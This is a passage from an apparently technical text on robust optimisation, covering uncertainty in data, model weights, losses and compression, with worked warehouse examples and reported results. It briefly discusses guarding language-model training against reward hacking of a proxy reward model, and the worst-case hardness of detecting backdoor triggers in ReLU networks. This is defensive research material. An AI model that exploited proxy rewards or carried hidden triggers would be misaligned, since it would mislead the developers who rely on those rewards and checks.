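The reference policy scores 0, so a positive value guarantees an improvement. For example, if $r=0.4$ and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation ($g=1$), the guaranteed true reward is 0.11 at a divergence of 1.1 but $-0.52$ at a divergence of 2. The objective therefore favours policies that raise the proxy reward with few other changes in behaviour.

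Liu and colleagues tested this in five settings, including simulated traffic, a pandemic and language-model training, with five random seeds each. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, the true reward was a model with 8 billion, and $r$ was 0.4. Their method had a better worst-case reward than an existing method that penalises distance from the reference policy, and the true reward of their method was competitive. An ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case reward. For traffic and the pandemic, they also scored the finished policies on 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlations. The robust policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

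The worst-case scores somewhat favour the new method because they use the kind of set it trained against, so the sampled rewards are a fairer test. The worst-case scores also leave out any run in which a policy did something the reference policy never does. Such runs matter most for reward hacking, because the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be in those runs. A developer can estimate $r$ by asking people to rate a sample of the reference policy's answers, but the only protection against new kinds of answers is to keep the policy from producing them or to collect ratings for them too.

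## Specifying the uncertainty set for the model

Changing the data or the loss alters the score of a model that the designer has already picked, so training can look for the change that makes the score worst. Changing the model class has no effect on that score. For example, once the designer has picked a slope of 2 for the warehouse, its average loss depends on the records and the loss function, not on which other slopes training could have picked.

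### Three ways to make the class uncertain

Putting the possible classes under the maximum, as in $\min_h\max_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}R(h;\hat P)$, gives ordinary ERM because $R$ doesn't depend on $\tilde{\mathcal H}$. The reverse order, $\max_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}\min_{h\in\tilde{\mathcal H}}R(h;\hat P)$, does depend on the class, but it lets the learner choose $h$ after the class is known. This is sensitivity analysis, and the perturbed ERM problem of Pfau and Jung has the same form because it minimises over the perturbed class. A designer who must commit to one model before the class is known has to decide exactly what is uncertain.

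| What the designer doesn't know | Training problem |
|---|---|
| Which model will actually run | $\min_h\ \max_{h'\in\mathcal N(h)}R(h';\hat P)$ |
| Which class will have to contain the model | $\min_{h\in\bigcap\tilde{\mathcal H}}R(h;\hat P)$ |
| Which class is the fair comparison | $\min_h\ \max_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}\big[R(h;\hat P)-\min_{h'\in\tilde{\mathcal H}}R(h';\hat P)\big]$ |

In the top row, $\mathcal N(h)$ is the set of models that $h$ might turn into, for example through rounding.

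The middle row applies when one model has to work on several devices. Suppose the warehouse will install one of two controllers. One stores slopes that are multiples of 0.3 and the other stores multiples of 0.5, so only multiples of 1.5 work on both. The best of these is 1.5, with an average squared error of 1.42. If the designer could choose the slope after learning which controller was installed, they would use 2.1 for the first and 2 for the second, with average errors of 0.70 and 0.67. If the model classes have an empty intersection, the designer has to train more than one model. Restricting the model to the intersection is equivalent to giving it an infinite loss whenever the class doesn't contain it, and with that loss the maximum can be taken over the class as well.

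The bottom row changes less than it seems to. With the data and loss fixed, $R(h;\hat P)$ is the same for every class, so

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}\Big[R(h;\hat P)-\min_{h'\in\tilde{\mathcal H}}R(h';\hat P)\Big]=R(h;\hat P)-\min_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}\min_{h'\in\tilde{\mathcal H}}R(h';\hat P).$$

When the data and the loss are fixed, the subtracted term is a constant, so the model with the smallest worst-case regret is also the one with the smallest empirical risk. The comparator matters only when the data or the loss can vary too. In the example with a hard and an easy population, a new measurement changed the minimax-regret choice from model B to model A. A designer who is unsure whether to compare against rules that use this measurement gets the same answer as one who is sure they should be included, because a richer comparator class never lowers regret. With the hard population alone,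 A would have the smaller regret under either comparison.

### When the deployed parameters differ from the trained ones

Most work on uncertain models concerns the top row, with changes in the parameters. Let $h_w$ be the model with parameters $w$, also called weights, and let $\mathcal V$ contain the possible changes. The problem is

$$\min_w\ \max_{v\in\mathcal V}\ R(h_{w+v};\hat P).$$

If a chip rounds every parameter to the nearest multiple of $q$, then $\mathcal V$ contains all changes of at most $q/2$ per parameter.

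Suppose training can reach two minima, with losses of 0.10 and 0.12, so ERM picks the first. Near a minimum with loss $R_0$ and curvature (second derivative) $\kappa$, a change of size $\rho$ raises the loss to about $R_0+\tfrac12\kappa\rho^2$.

| Minimum | Loss | Curvature | Loss after a change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.10 | 50 | 0.35 |
| Flat | 0.12 | 2 | 0.13 |

The flat minimum is the robust choice whenever the parameter can change by more than about 0.03. With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction, and the most harmful small change is in the direction of greatest curvature.

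For a linear rule, guarding against changes in the weights may bring no benefit. A change $v$ in the weights $w$ moves the prediction at $x$ by $v\cdot x$, which doesn't depend on $w$. In the warehouse example with absolute error, a slope that is off by 0.3 can add 0.3 hours to the error for each tonne of load, or 0.5 hours per delivery on average, whatever the original slope. This figure is too high for the whole dataset, because all the deliveries share the same faulty slope. At slope 2 the average error rises only from 0.67 to 0.77, since a change that worsens the forecast for the 5-hour delivery improves it for the 3-hour one. The best slope is still 2 when this possible error is taken into account.

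The designer's choice of units for $v$ matters more. Suppose each weight in the rule with both tonnes and pallets may be off by 1% of its own size. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-998,\,1000)$ both forecast 4 hours for a delivery of 2 tonnes on 2 pallets, but the forecast can be off by 0.04 hours with the small weights and about 40 hours with the large ones. If the set instead allows changes of a fixed size, the two rules appear equally safe.

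### Two gradients per update

In 2020, researchers published two similar methods for approximating the inner maximum in neural networks. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, repeat the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch of training data at the current weights $w$.
2. Take a step of length $\rho$ uphill, $v=\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
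3. Compute the gradient again at $w+v$.
4. Go back to $w$ and use this second gradient to update it.

The uphill step finds the worst change if the loss is roughly linear over the distance $\rho$. The method also leaves out the dependence of $v$ on $w$. Foret and colleagues tried including this dependence in an initial experiment, and the results got worse. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one, so it takes roughly twice as much compute.

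The two minima above show how this can steer training away from a sharp minimum. With a step size of 0.03, ordinary gradient descent in the valley with curvature 50 halves its distance from the bottom with each update and settles there. With the same step size and $\rho=0.1$, the two-gradient method keeps overshooting and ends up jumping between two points, one 0.3 to each side of the bottom. The loss at both points would be 2.35. Jumps of this size can carry it out of a narrow valley. In the valley with curvature 2, the two-gradient method settles within 0.01 of the bottom.

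Foret and colleagues wanted models that do better on new data, not models that survive rounding. They prove that, with high probability and under some technical conditions,

$$R(h_w;P)\ \le\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}R(h_{w+v};\hat P)+g\big(\|w\|^2/\rho^2\big)$$

for an increasing function $g$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method reduced the test error of one image classifier from 2.2% to 1.6%. On the harder CIFAR-100 the error of the same type of network fell from 16.1% to 12.8%. These are averages over five runs, and ordinary training could make twice as many passes through the data, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. But they are errors of networks whose weights were intact, and say little directly about tolerance to faults.

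*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) applies the idea to adversarial training, which fits a network to altered inputs. One such network resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images. The paper links this gap to sharp minima, and its method trains the network against the worst changes to both weights and inputs. Approximating the worst weight change with one gradient ascent step per update was enough to improve robustness.

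The paper also limits the change in each layer to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The pairs $(1,2)$ and $(10,\,0.2)$ both double the input, but adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output per unit of input by 0.1 for the first pair and by 1 for the second. The same function therefore looks ten times as sensitive when written with the second pair. If each weight may instead change by up to 5%, the worst case is the same for both pairs.

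*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that perturbing the weights helped mainly by reducing overfitting to the altered training images. Allowing large changes in the weights left the network much less robust to altered inputs than allowing smaller ones. The paper attributes this to the network having to use capacity to tolerate changes in its own weights. A designer therefore can't assume that making a network robust to weight changes also makes it robust to altered inputs.

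Both methods from 2020 are now best seen as components. Adversarial weight perturbation was still used in 2025 to prepare networks for rounding, but for making image classifiers robust, it has become less important than data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The 2020 experiments on sharpness-aware minimisation used image classifiers that are small by current standards, so they don't show whether doubling the computation for each update is worthwhile for a large model in 2026.

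### Bounding the effect of a weight change

Min-max training is also somewhat awkward here because the maximisation and the minimisation both change the same parameters. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) avoid the inner maximisation by deriving a bound on the damage that weight perturbations can do and adding it to the training loss.

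The bound is easy to derive for the last layer of a classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the layer's inputs $z$. If every weight can change by at most $\epsilon$, each score moves by at most $\epsilon\|z\|_1$. In the worst case, the winning score falls by this amount and the runner-up's rises by it, so the gap between them shrinks by $2\epsilon\|z\|_1$. Suppose the absolute values of the inputs add up to 10 and the gap is 1. The predicted class then stays the same as long as every weight changes by less than 0.05, so the designer could round the weights to multiples of 0.08, which changes each by at most 0.04.

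When an earlier layer changes, the bound contains an extra factor for each later layer the error passes through. In a deep network, the product of these factors can be very large even if the change does little actual damage.

### Training a network for compression

Often the designer knows roughly how the model will change because they plan to change it themselves. Networks for small devices go through compression, either by pruning, which deletes parameters, or by quantisation, which stores them with fewer bits. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, train networks to stay accurate and provably robust afterwards. Their method, CACTUS, minimises the average loss over a set of compressed versions:

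$$\min_w\ \frac1{|\mathcal C(w)|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C(w)}\Big[\lambda\,L_{\text{std}}(c)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{cert}}(c)\Big].$$

The set $\mathcal C(w)$ contains the full network and its compressed versions, $L_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $L_{\text{cert}}$ is an estimate of the loss under the worst allowed change to the input. For pruning, each update uses the full network and one version with 25%, 50% or 75% of the weights removed. Averaging is reasonable here because no adversary picks the pruned version. Xu and Singh start from an ideal objective that uses the best pruned network at each pruning level, since the designer can choose which weights to delete.

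Quantisation needs a different approach because rounding has no useful gradient. CACTUS trains against the worst change of at most $\eta$ in each weight. If the rounding step is no larger than $\eta$, the rounded network is in the uncertainty set, so its loss can't exceed the worst case. But this guarantee requires the exact worst case, and the gradient search only approximates it. Xu and Singh therefore run a separate verifier on the compressed network. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network's answer is right under every allowed change to the input.

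The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10, where each colour value may change by 8/255 of its range. SABR is a certified training method that ignores compression, and QA-IBP is an earlier method designed for 8-bit networks.

| Method | Standard, full precision | Certified, full precision | Standard, 8-bit | Certified, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 52.4 | 35.1 | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| QA-IBP | 36.8 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 20.8 |
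| CACTUS | 51.3 | 32.7 | 49.4 | 28.8 |

Rounding removed nearly all of SABR's certified accuracy but lowered its standard accuracy by only ten points, so testing standard accuracy alone after compression would have missed most of the loss. CACTUS gave up about two and a half points of certified accuracy at full precision and lost about four more to rounding.

The choice of $\eta$ has a large effect. These are certified accuracies in the same setting:

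| Largest weight change in training | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.25 | 32.7 | 28.8 |
| 0.5 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 15.9 |

At $\eta=1$ rounding does no harm, but only because the network is already poor.

The advantage was less consistent for pruning. Xu and Singh compared CACTUS with SABR and two specialised pruning methods at 50% and 70% pruning, on CIFAR-10 and on the MNIST handwritten digits. Taking the better of two ways to prune the CACTUS network, it had the highest certified accuracy in six of eight settings. (The text mentions one exception, but the reported figures contain two, both on MNIST with the smaller input changes.)

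Training a network to withstand one kind of compression only partly protected it against the other. A network trained for pruning had a certified accuracy of 21.6% after 8-bit rounding, compared with 27.5% for a network trained for both. The networks all have about seven layers and the images are small, so the results are encouraging for small devices, but large models remain untested.

### Classes that contain only stable models

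A designer can also remove unstable models from the class before training. Capping the warehouse slope does this because the slope is the rule's Lipschitz constant. If the scale is off by 0.3 tonnes, the forecast changes by 0.6 hours at slope 2 but by at most 0.45 hours under a cap of 1.5. The capped rule fits the records less well.

Brau and colleagues explain how to do the same with neural networks. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the scores, with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way, and let $M$ be the gap between the two highest scores. Then no change to the input of length less than

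$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the answer. A change of length $s$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Ls$. The gap shrinks fastest when this movement lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, $Ls/\sqrt2$ each, so it shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,Ls$. With $L=1$ and top scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the certified radius is 0.99. The calculation needs only the scores, which the network computes anyway.

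$L$ is hard to determine. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each it is 1,024, which makes the certified radius tiny. Designers therefore force every layer to have a constant of at most 1. For a linear layer, this means the weight matrix must not stretch any input. Some methods add a penalty that pushes the weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths, but this satisfies the constraint only approximately. Most methods instead compute the matrix from freely trained parameters, using a formula whose output always satisfies the constraint. A few use an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

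Training also has to make the gap $M$ large, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero. A suitable loss penalises every training point whose gap is below $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius the designer wants. But a large gap alone does not make a network robust. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary network whose gap is 10.2 at one photograph but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In the same comparison, a Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for a CIFAR-10 image.

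The certificate guarantees only that the network's prediction stays the same within the certified radius. The prediction may still be wrong, as when the network classifies a lorry as a ship, so researchers report the share of test points that are both correctly classified and certified.

Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually falls, and it falls further when the designer chooses a larger radius. SABR classified 52% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly in the experiments above, while the sharpness-aware network of Foret and colleagues classified 98% correctly. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much certified robustness can reduce accuracy, because SABR doesn't use Lipschitz-bounded layers and the two networks differ in size. Doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from training rather than from the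 model class itself, because one family of Lipschitz-bounded networks can approximate any function with a single output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a bounded set. Whether this extends to several outputs, which most classifiers need, is still an open question.

The approach doesn't yet work well for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Replacements for these layers exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. Randomised smoothing can certify a model that the designer can't constrain. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the majority answer. Its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and each prediction requires running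 the model many times.

Errors in the certifying program can also invalidate a certificate. A common method for estimating how much a matrix stretches its input approaches the answer from below, so it can underestimate $L$. If $L$ is 10% too small, the radius is about 11% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a model that a flawed program certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although adversarial examples existed within the certified distance. Rounding can also invalidate a certificate by pushing a layer's constant slightly above 1. A designer who plans to compress the network should compute $L$ from the compressed weights.

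### Dropout as a worst case over data

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a model during training, so it looks like protection against changes in the model. For a linear rule it deletes each feature with probability $\delta$ and multiplies the remaining ones by $1/(1-\delta)$ to keep the average the same. Let $\xi_j$ be the random factor on feature $j$. Since

$$\sum_jw_j(\xi_jx_j)=\sum_j(\xi_jw_j)x_j,$$

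deleting a feature is the same as deleting its weight. The designer can describe the perturbation as a change in the data or in the model.

*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) proves that dropout solves a DRO problem. The uncertainty set contains every distribution in which the factors $\xi_j$ are independent of one another and of the data, average 1, and lie between 0 and $1/(1-\delta)$. The result covers generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. The loss in these models is convex in the prediction, so spreading a factor further from its average never lowers the expected loss. The worst distribution therefore puts all its mass on the two ends of the interval, and an average of 1 requires a probability of exactly $\delta$ at 0. This distribution is dropout noise, and it is the worst case for every choice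 of weights, so training needs no inner search.

In linear regression with squared error, dropout adds

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_jw_j^2\,\overline{x_j^2}$$

to the average loss, where $\overline{x_j^2}$ is the average square of feature $j$. The squared warehouse loads average 3, so at $\delta=0.25$ the extra term is $w^2$ and the best slope is 1.5, as it was with the augmented records. More data of the same kind wouldn't bring it back to 2, unless the designer also lowered $\delta$. With both tonnes and pallets, dropout gives each a weight of 0.86, because depending on two features is safer when each can disappear independently.

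At slope 1.5, the training loss of 3.67 is an upper limit on the loss under every distribution in the set. If the scale randomly reads 20% too high or 20% too low, equally often, the average squared error is 1.69, which is below the limit. But if the scale always reads 20% too low, the factor averages 0.8 and the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that affect several features together. The set generally excludes the true data distribution because its distributions contain only rescaled versions of the recorded points.

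The result extends to dropping units in networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, it gives a useful way to think about dropout but no guarantee.

### Guarantees that depend little on the class

A designer may also be unsure how large the class should be. Under ERM, a larger class can include a better model, but it also gives training more ways to fit noise. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2021) shows that DRO has guarantees that do not depend on most of the class.

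Let $h^*$ be the best model in the class for the true distribution $P$, and let $\hat h$ be the DRO solution. If the uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$ contains $P$, then

$$R(\hat h;P)\ \le\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}R(\hat h;Q)\ \le\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}R(h^*;Q).$$

The left inequality holds because $P$ is one of the distributions in the maximum, and the right one because $\hat h$ has the smallest worst-case risk in the class. Subtracting $R(h^*;P)$ bounds the excess risk of $\hat h$ by the gap between the worst-case and true risks of $h^*$, which involves no other model. For ERM, the left inequality can fail because the empirical risk of a fitted model can be below its true risk, so proofs usually have to control the error for every model that training might return.

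If a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains $P$, every distribution in the ball is within $2\varepsilon$ of $P$, so the excess risk is at most $2K(h^*)\,\varepsilon$. Suppose the best warehouse slope for the true distribution is 2, the loss is absolute error and the radius is 0.3. The DRO rule is then at most 1.2 hours worse than the best rule. Adding thousands of complicated rules to the class would not change this bound as long as none of them was better than slope 2. If one were, $h^*$ would change and the bound could get larger or smaller.

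The difficulty is making the ball large enough to contain $P$. For a Wasserstein ball and $d$-dimensional data, the bound shrinks like $m^{-1/\max(d,2)}$, where $m$ is the number of records. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data. Zeng and Lam get a faster rate with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions by the averages of a family of smooth functions. Halving their bound takes only four times as much data in any dimension, but the loss of $h^*$ must belong to the family, and many common losses don't. A divergence ball around the records never contains a continuous distribution, so the result for chi-squared balls covers only data with finitely many possible values.

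DRO's bound can also be worse than ERM's when the model class is small and simple. Controlling the error of every model in such a class is easy, so protecting against a ball of distributions is unnecessarily cautious.

In Zeng and Lam's simulation, with 200 very noisy data points in five dimensions, ERM's excess risk was about 10 and DRO's was below $10^{-20}$. The loss was $\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+z\cdot(\theta-v)$, where $\theta$ is the decision, $v$ is known and $z$ is noise with mean zero. At $\theta=v$ the loss is zero whatever the noise, so a method that avoids sensitivity to the data tends to choose this decision, which is also the best one. Zeng and Lam also used the best-performing radius from a list, which further favours DRO. The experiment illustrates the theorem well, but few practical problems have a best model whose loss doesn't depend on the data.

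## Combining the three sets in one objective

In a single delivery, the scale may misread the load, the controller may have rounded the slope, and a late lorry may cost more than the designer expected. Together, these problems can do more harm than the sum of their separate harms, and a designer who protects against each one separately misses this combined harm.

### The joint objective

Suppose the designer chooses the weights $w$. Afterwards the data may follow any distribution $Q$ in a set $\mathcal Q$, the stored weights may turn into $w+v$ for any $v$ in $\mathcal V$, and the loss may turn out to be any $L$ in $\mathcal L$. The joint problem is

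$$\min_w\ \max_{(Q,v,L)\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim Q}\,[L(z,h_{w+v})].$$

The set $\mathcal U$ contains triples, as in Pfau and Jung's perturbed problem, but each triple contains the realised model instead of the model class.

An example with a single data point shows how the components interact. Suppose the point has input 2 and target 1, the model has weight 1, and the loss is absolute error. The prediction is $1\times2=2$, so the loss is 1.

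| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Input rises by 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weight rises by 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Every error costs 1.5 times as much | 1.5 |
| Input and weight both rise | 1.205 |
| All three | 1.8075 |

Adding the three separate increases to the original loss gives 1.7, which is 0.1075 too low. Most of the gap, 0.1, arises because the cost factor also multiplies the 0.2 of extra error from the other two changes. The remaining 0.0075 is the product of the input error and the weight error, $0.1\times0.05=0.005$, multiplied by the cost factor.

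The product of the two errors can also reduce the loss. If the target is 3, the prediction of 2 is too low, and the harmful changes reduce the input to 1.9 and the weight to 0.95. Each change alone adds 0.1 to the loss. Together they give a prediction of 1.805 and a loss of 1.195, an increase of 0.195 instead of 0.2. In both cases the product raises the prediction by 0.005, which increases the loss when the prediction is too high and reduces it when the prediction is too low. With the cost factor, the loss is 1.7925, still more than 1.7.

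A bound for a fixed model follows from the Lipschitz constants. Let $\varepsilon$ be the Wasserstein radius for the data, $\rho$ the largest change in the weights and $C\ge1$ the largest cost factor. Let $K_w$ be the Lipschitz constant of the empirical risk in the weights. If the loss is never negative, every allowed triple has a risk of at most

$$C\Big[R(h_w;\hat P)+K_w\,\rho+\varepsilon\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}K(h_{w+v})\Big].$$

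To prove this, we first change the weights, which raises the empirical risk by at most $K_w\rho$. We then move the data, which raises the risk of the changed model by at most $\varepsilon K(h_{w+v})$, and multiply the total by the cost factor. In the example with target 1, $K_w$ is 2 and $K$ is at most 1.05, so the bound is $1.5\,(1+0.1+0.105)=1.8075$, which equals the true worst case. With target 3, the bound is the same but slightly above the true worst case.

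So a joint guarantee exists whenever these constants are finite. The constant $K$ is defined for the changed weights, so computing it from the weights as trained leaves out the interaction.

### Product sets and shared budgets

A product set, $\mathcal U=\mathcal Q\times\mathcal V\times\mathcal L$, allows all three components to be at their worst together. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the input error, weight error and cost increase, each as a fraction of its maximum, so that $a=0.5$ means an input error of 0.05. The product set lets each fraction go up to 1. A budgeted set also limits their total, for example by requiring $a+b+c\le\Gamma$. Setting $\Gamma=3$ gives the product set.

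| Allowed changes in the example with target 1 | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Any one component | 1.50 |
| $a+b+c\le1$ | 1.50 |
| $a^2+b^2+c^2\le1$ | 1.54 |
| Any two components | 1.65 |
| All three | 1.81 |

With a budget of 1 on the sum of the three changes, the adversary changes only the cost factor. With a budget on the sum of their squares, small changes to the input and weight use very little of the budget, so the worst case includes some of all three.

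The choice of set also affects which model we get from training. In this example, we train on the three correct warehouse records with absolute error as the loss. The loads may move within a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.4 tonnes, the stored slope may be off by 0.1, and the loss on every error may be up to twice as large.

| Slope | Worst loss if one component can change | Worst loss if all three can change |
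|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 1.45 | 2.92 |
| 1.59 | 1.61 | 2.89 |

The best slope is 1.82 against one change at a time and 1.59 against the product set. The smaller slope lowers the joint worst case by about 1%, but it raises the worst case by about 10% if only one component changes. Under the product set, the cost factor doubles the worst loss of every slope, so it does not affect the choice. If only one component can change, the doubled cost applies to the original data, where the best slope is 2, so the solution moves up towards 2.

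A budget makes sense if the components fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each is at its worst on 1% of days, independently of the others. At least two are then at their worst together on roughly one day in 3,400, but all three on only one day in a million, so protection against any two covers nearly everything. A product set is safer if one cause can affect several components. For example, an attacker with access to both the sensors and the stored model will use both, and an overheated cabinet can disturb the scale and the controller at the same time.

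Budgets can also apply within one component. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025), a paper on preference-robust optimisation, represents the unknown utility function as a set of increments, each known only to lie in a range. A parameter $\Gamma$ tightens some of the ranges, so the decision is less cautious than it would be if every increment could take the worst value in its full range.

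There is no natural way to convert between the shares $a$, $b$ and $c$. Whether half the largest input error is as likely as half the largest rounding error depends on the equipment. A designer who hasn't measured this may do better with a simple limit on the number of components that fail.

### Who moves first

An adversary can make consecutive moves in any order without changing the maximum, provided the sets it chooses from stay the same. For example, it can choose the worst distribution before or after the worst weight change. The order matters when the designer, a user or chance moves in between.

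Suppose the target is 2, so the rule is exactly right with input 2 and weight 1, and a fault shifts the weight up or down by 0.05 at random. An attacker who must alter the input before the fault occurs does best by raising it to 2.1, which gives an average loss of 0.105. An attacker who sees the fault first can raise the input if the weight went up and lower it if the weight went down, which gives an average loss of 0.2. A designer who trains against the worst input for each random fault assumes the second attacker, who causes nearly twice the average loss.

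The users' moves matter in the same way. In the example of the alarm for late lorries, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs between 1 and 5. Suppose a lorry's chance of being late is between 10% and 40%. Staff who know neither the chance of lateness nor the cost of a miss, and who can't randomise, should always raise the alarm, at an average cost of up to 0.9. If they learn both numbers before deciding, the worst case falls to 0.83, which occurs when the chance of lateness is 1 in 6 and a miss costs 5. Staff who know neither number can achieve the same worst case by randomising, because raising the alarm five times out of six keeps the average cost at or below 0.83 whatever the two numbers are. But staff who know that a miss costs 1 can stay silent, at an average cost of at most 0.4. No fixed policy can match that and also keep the average cost at or below 0.83 when a miss costs 5.

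Contamination comes before training, so it stays outside the maximum, and the designer again centres $\mathcal Q$ on an estimate of the clean source.

A backdoor attack has yet another order of choices. The attacker commits to one trigger, which must then work on every input in some set. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that detecting such a trigger is harder in the worst case than checking robustness around an input. The proof covers triggers built from a finite set of values and networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method can detect these triggers in every case by running a robustness checker a moderate number of times.

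### Why uncertain weights make checking harder

For a single weight, the worst case in the joint objective is easy to find. With absolute error and a linear rule, it equals the cost factor times

$$\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m|y_i-(w+v)\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w+v\|_*\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is convex in $v$, so if each weight may move up or down by a fixed amount, the worst change is at a corner of the box of allowed changes. The number of corners doubles with each weight, so 30 weights give about a billion corners to check.

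In a network with several layers, uncertain weights also multiply one another. Wurm shows how this affects the difficulty of checking whether a ReLU network's output stays within a given range. When only the input is uncertain, the weights are known constants, and linear equations and inequalities describe the network's computation. The check is then co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. When the weights are uncertain, products of unknowns appear, and the check becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

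Uncertain weights make verification hard even in a network whose units simply pass on the weighted sums they receive. The verification problems that researchers had already studied for such networks can all be solved in polynomial time. With uncertain weights, the problem remains hard even when every weight must stay within a narrow range. These are worst-case results, so a particular small network may still be easy to check. But under standard assumptions they rule out a fast exact method for all networks, so designers rely on bounds and on attacks that search for bad changes.

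### Changing inputs and weights together

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive a bound for simultaneous changes in the input and the weights. Like the earlier bound for weight changes alone, it concerns the gap between the scores of two classes. Suppose each input value can change by up to $\epsilon_x$ and each weight in one layer, other than the last, by up to $\epsilon_w$. The gap then changes by at most

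$$A\,\Big[\epsilon_w\|z\|_1+\epsilon_x\,B\,\big(\|W\|_\infty+d\,\epsilon_w\big)\Big].$$

Here $z$ contains the values that enter the changed layer when the input is correct, $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, and $d$ is the number of weights per unit. The norm $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. $B$ is the product of these norms over the earlier layers, and $A$ accounts for how much the later layers can magnify an error. The term with $\epsilon_x\epsilon_w$ is the interaction. For a layer with one input of 2 and one weight of 1, the bracket is $0.05\times2+0.1\times(1+0.05)=0.205$, as in the worked example.

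A second theorem covers changes in every layer, but its formula can fail when some weights are negative, because it assumes that a unit's output is largest when all the weights rise. Suppose a network has an input of 1, two first-layer units with weights 1 and 0.5, one second-layer unit with weights 1 and −1, and two classes with identical output weights, so the gap starts at zero. If every weight can change by 0.1 and the input stays fixed, the formula gives a maximum gap of 0.134. But setting the first-layer weights to 1.1 and 0.4 and the second-layer weights to 1.1 and −0.9, and moving the output weights apart by 0.2, produces a gap of 0.17. Taking absolute values of the weights before adding the allowed change makes the bound valid but looser.

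This matters for certification but less for training, where Tsai and colleagues add the two parts of the bound to the loss as penalties, one for input changes and one for weight changes. They tested this on MNIST handwritten digits with a network of four dense layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. A joint attack altered both the input and the weights at each of 100 steps, in the directions that raised the loss. They repeated the attack for a range of input and weight perturbation sizes and summarised test accuracy over the range in an area score.

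Adversarial training made the network more robust to altered inputs but less robust to altered weights than ordinary training did. Training against weight changes made the network only slightly more robust to altered inputs than ordinary training did. Adding the weight penalty to adversarial training raised the area score by about 24% over adversarial training alone. This combination also did better than the two penalties without adversarial training, which suggests that searching for bad inputs during training is worth the extra computation.

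The comparison is limited because the networks trained with different input radii and the result comes from one small architecture. But *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) later found a similar conflict in small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. The experiment set random weights to zero, as a faulty memory cell might. The adversarially trained network lost accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the difference was clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed.

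They also measured faults and attacks together. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the adversarially trained network lost when 40% of its remaining weights failed, when an attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, and when both happened.

| Weights pruned beforehand | Faults alone | Attack alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| 20% | 17.5 | 6.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
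| 40% | 4.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| 60% | 9.3 | 6.1 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 26.0 | 8.7 | 34.7 | 43.5 |

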